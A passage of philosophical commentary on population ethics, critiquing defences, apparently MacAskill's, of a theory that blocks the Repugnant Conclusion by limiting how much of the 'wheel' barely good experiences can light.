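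The part that blocks the Repugnant Conclusion is less secure. The grid gives barely good experiences only the middle square, and the full theory must likewise assume that they can light only a limited part of the wheel. MacAskill argues, among other defenses, that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. This defense is independent of the paradox, but it doesn't cover lives that combine great joys with almost equally great miseries, which can contain every kind of experience and still be barely worth living overall. MacAskill is inclined to accept that enough of these lives would be better than a smaller number of wonderful ones, and he doesn't find that version repugnant.

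His other defense is that the limit fits our considered judgments, including the judgment that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. A firm judgment can properly shape a theory, since that is how reflective equilibrium works. But if the repugnance of the drab world helped set the limit on how much of the wheel barely good experiences can light, then the fact that the theory ranks the drab world as worse is no further evidence for it.
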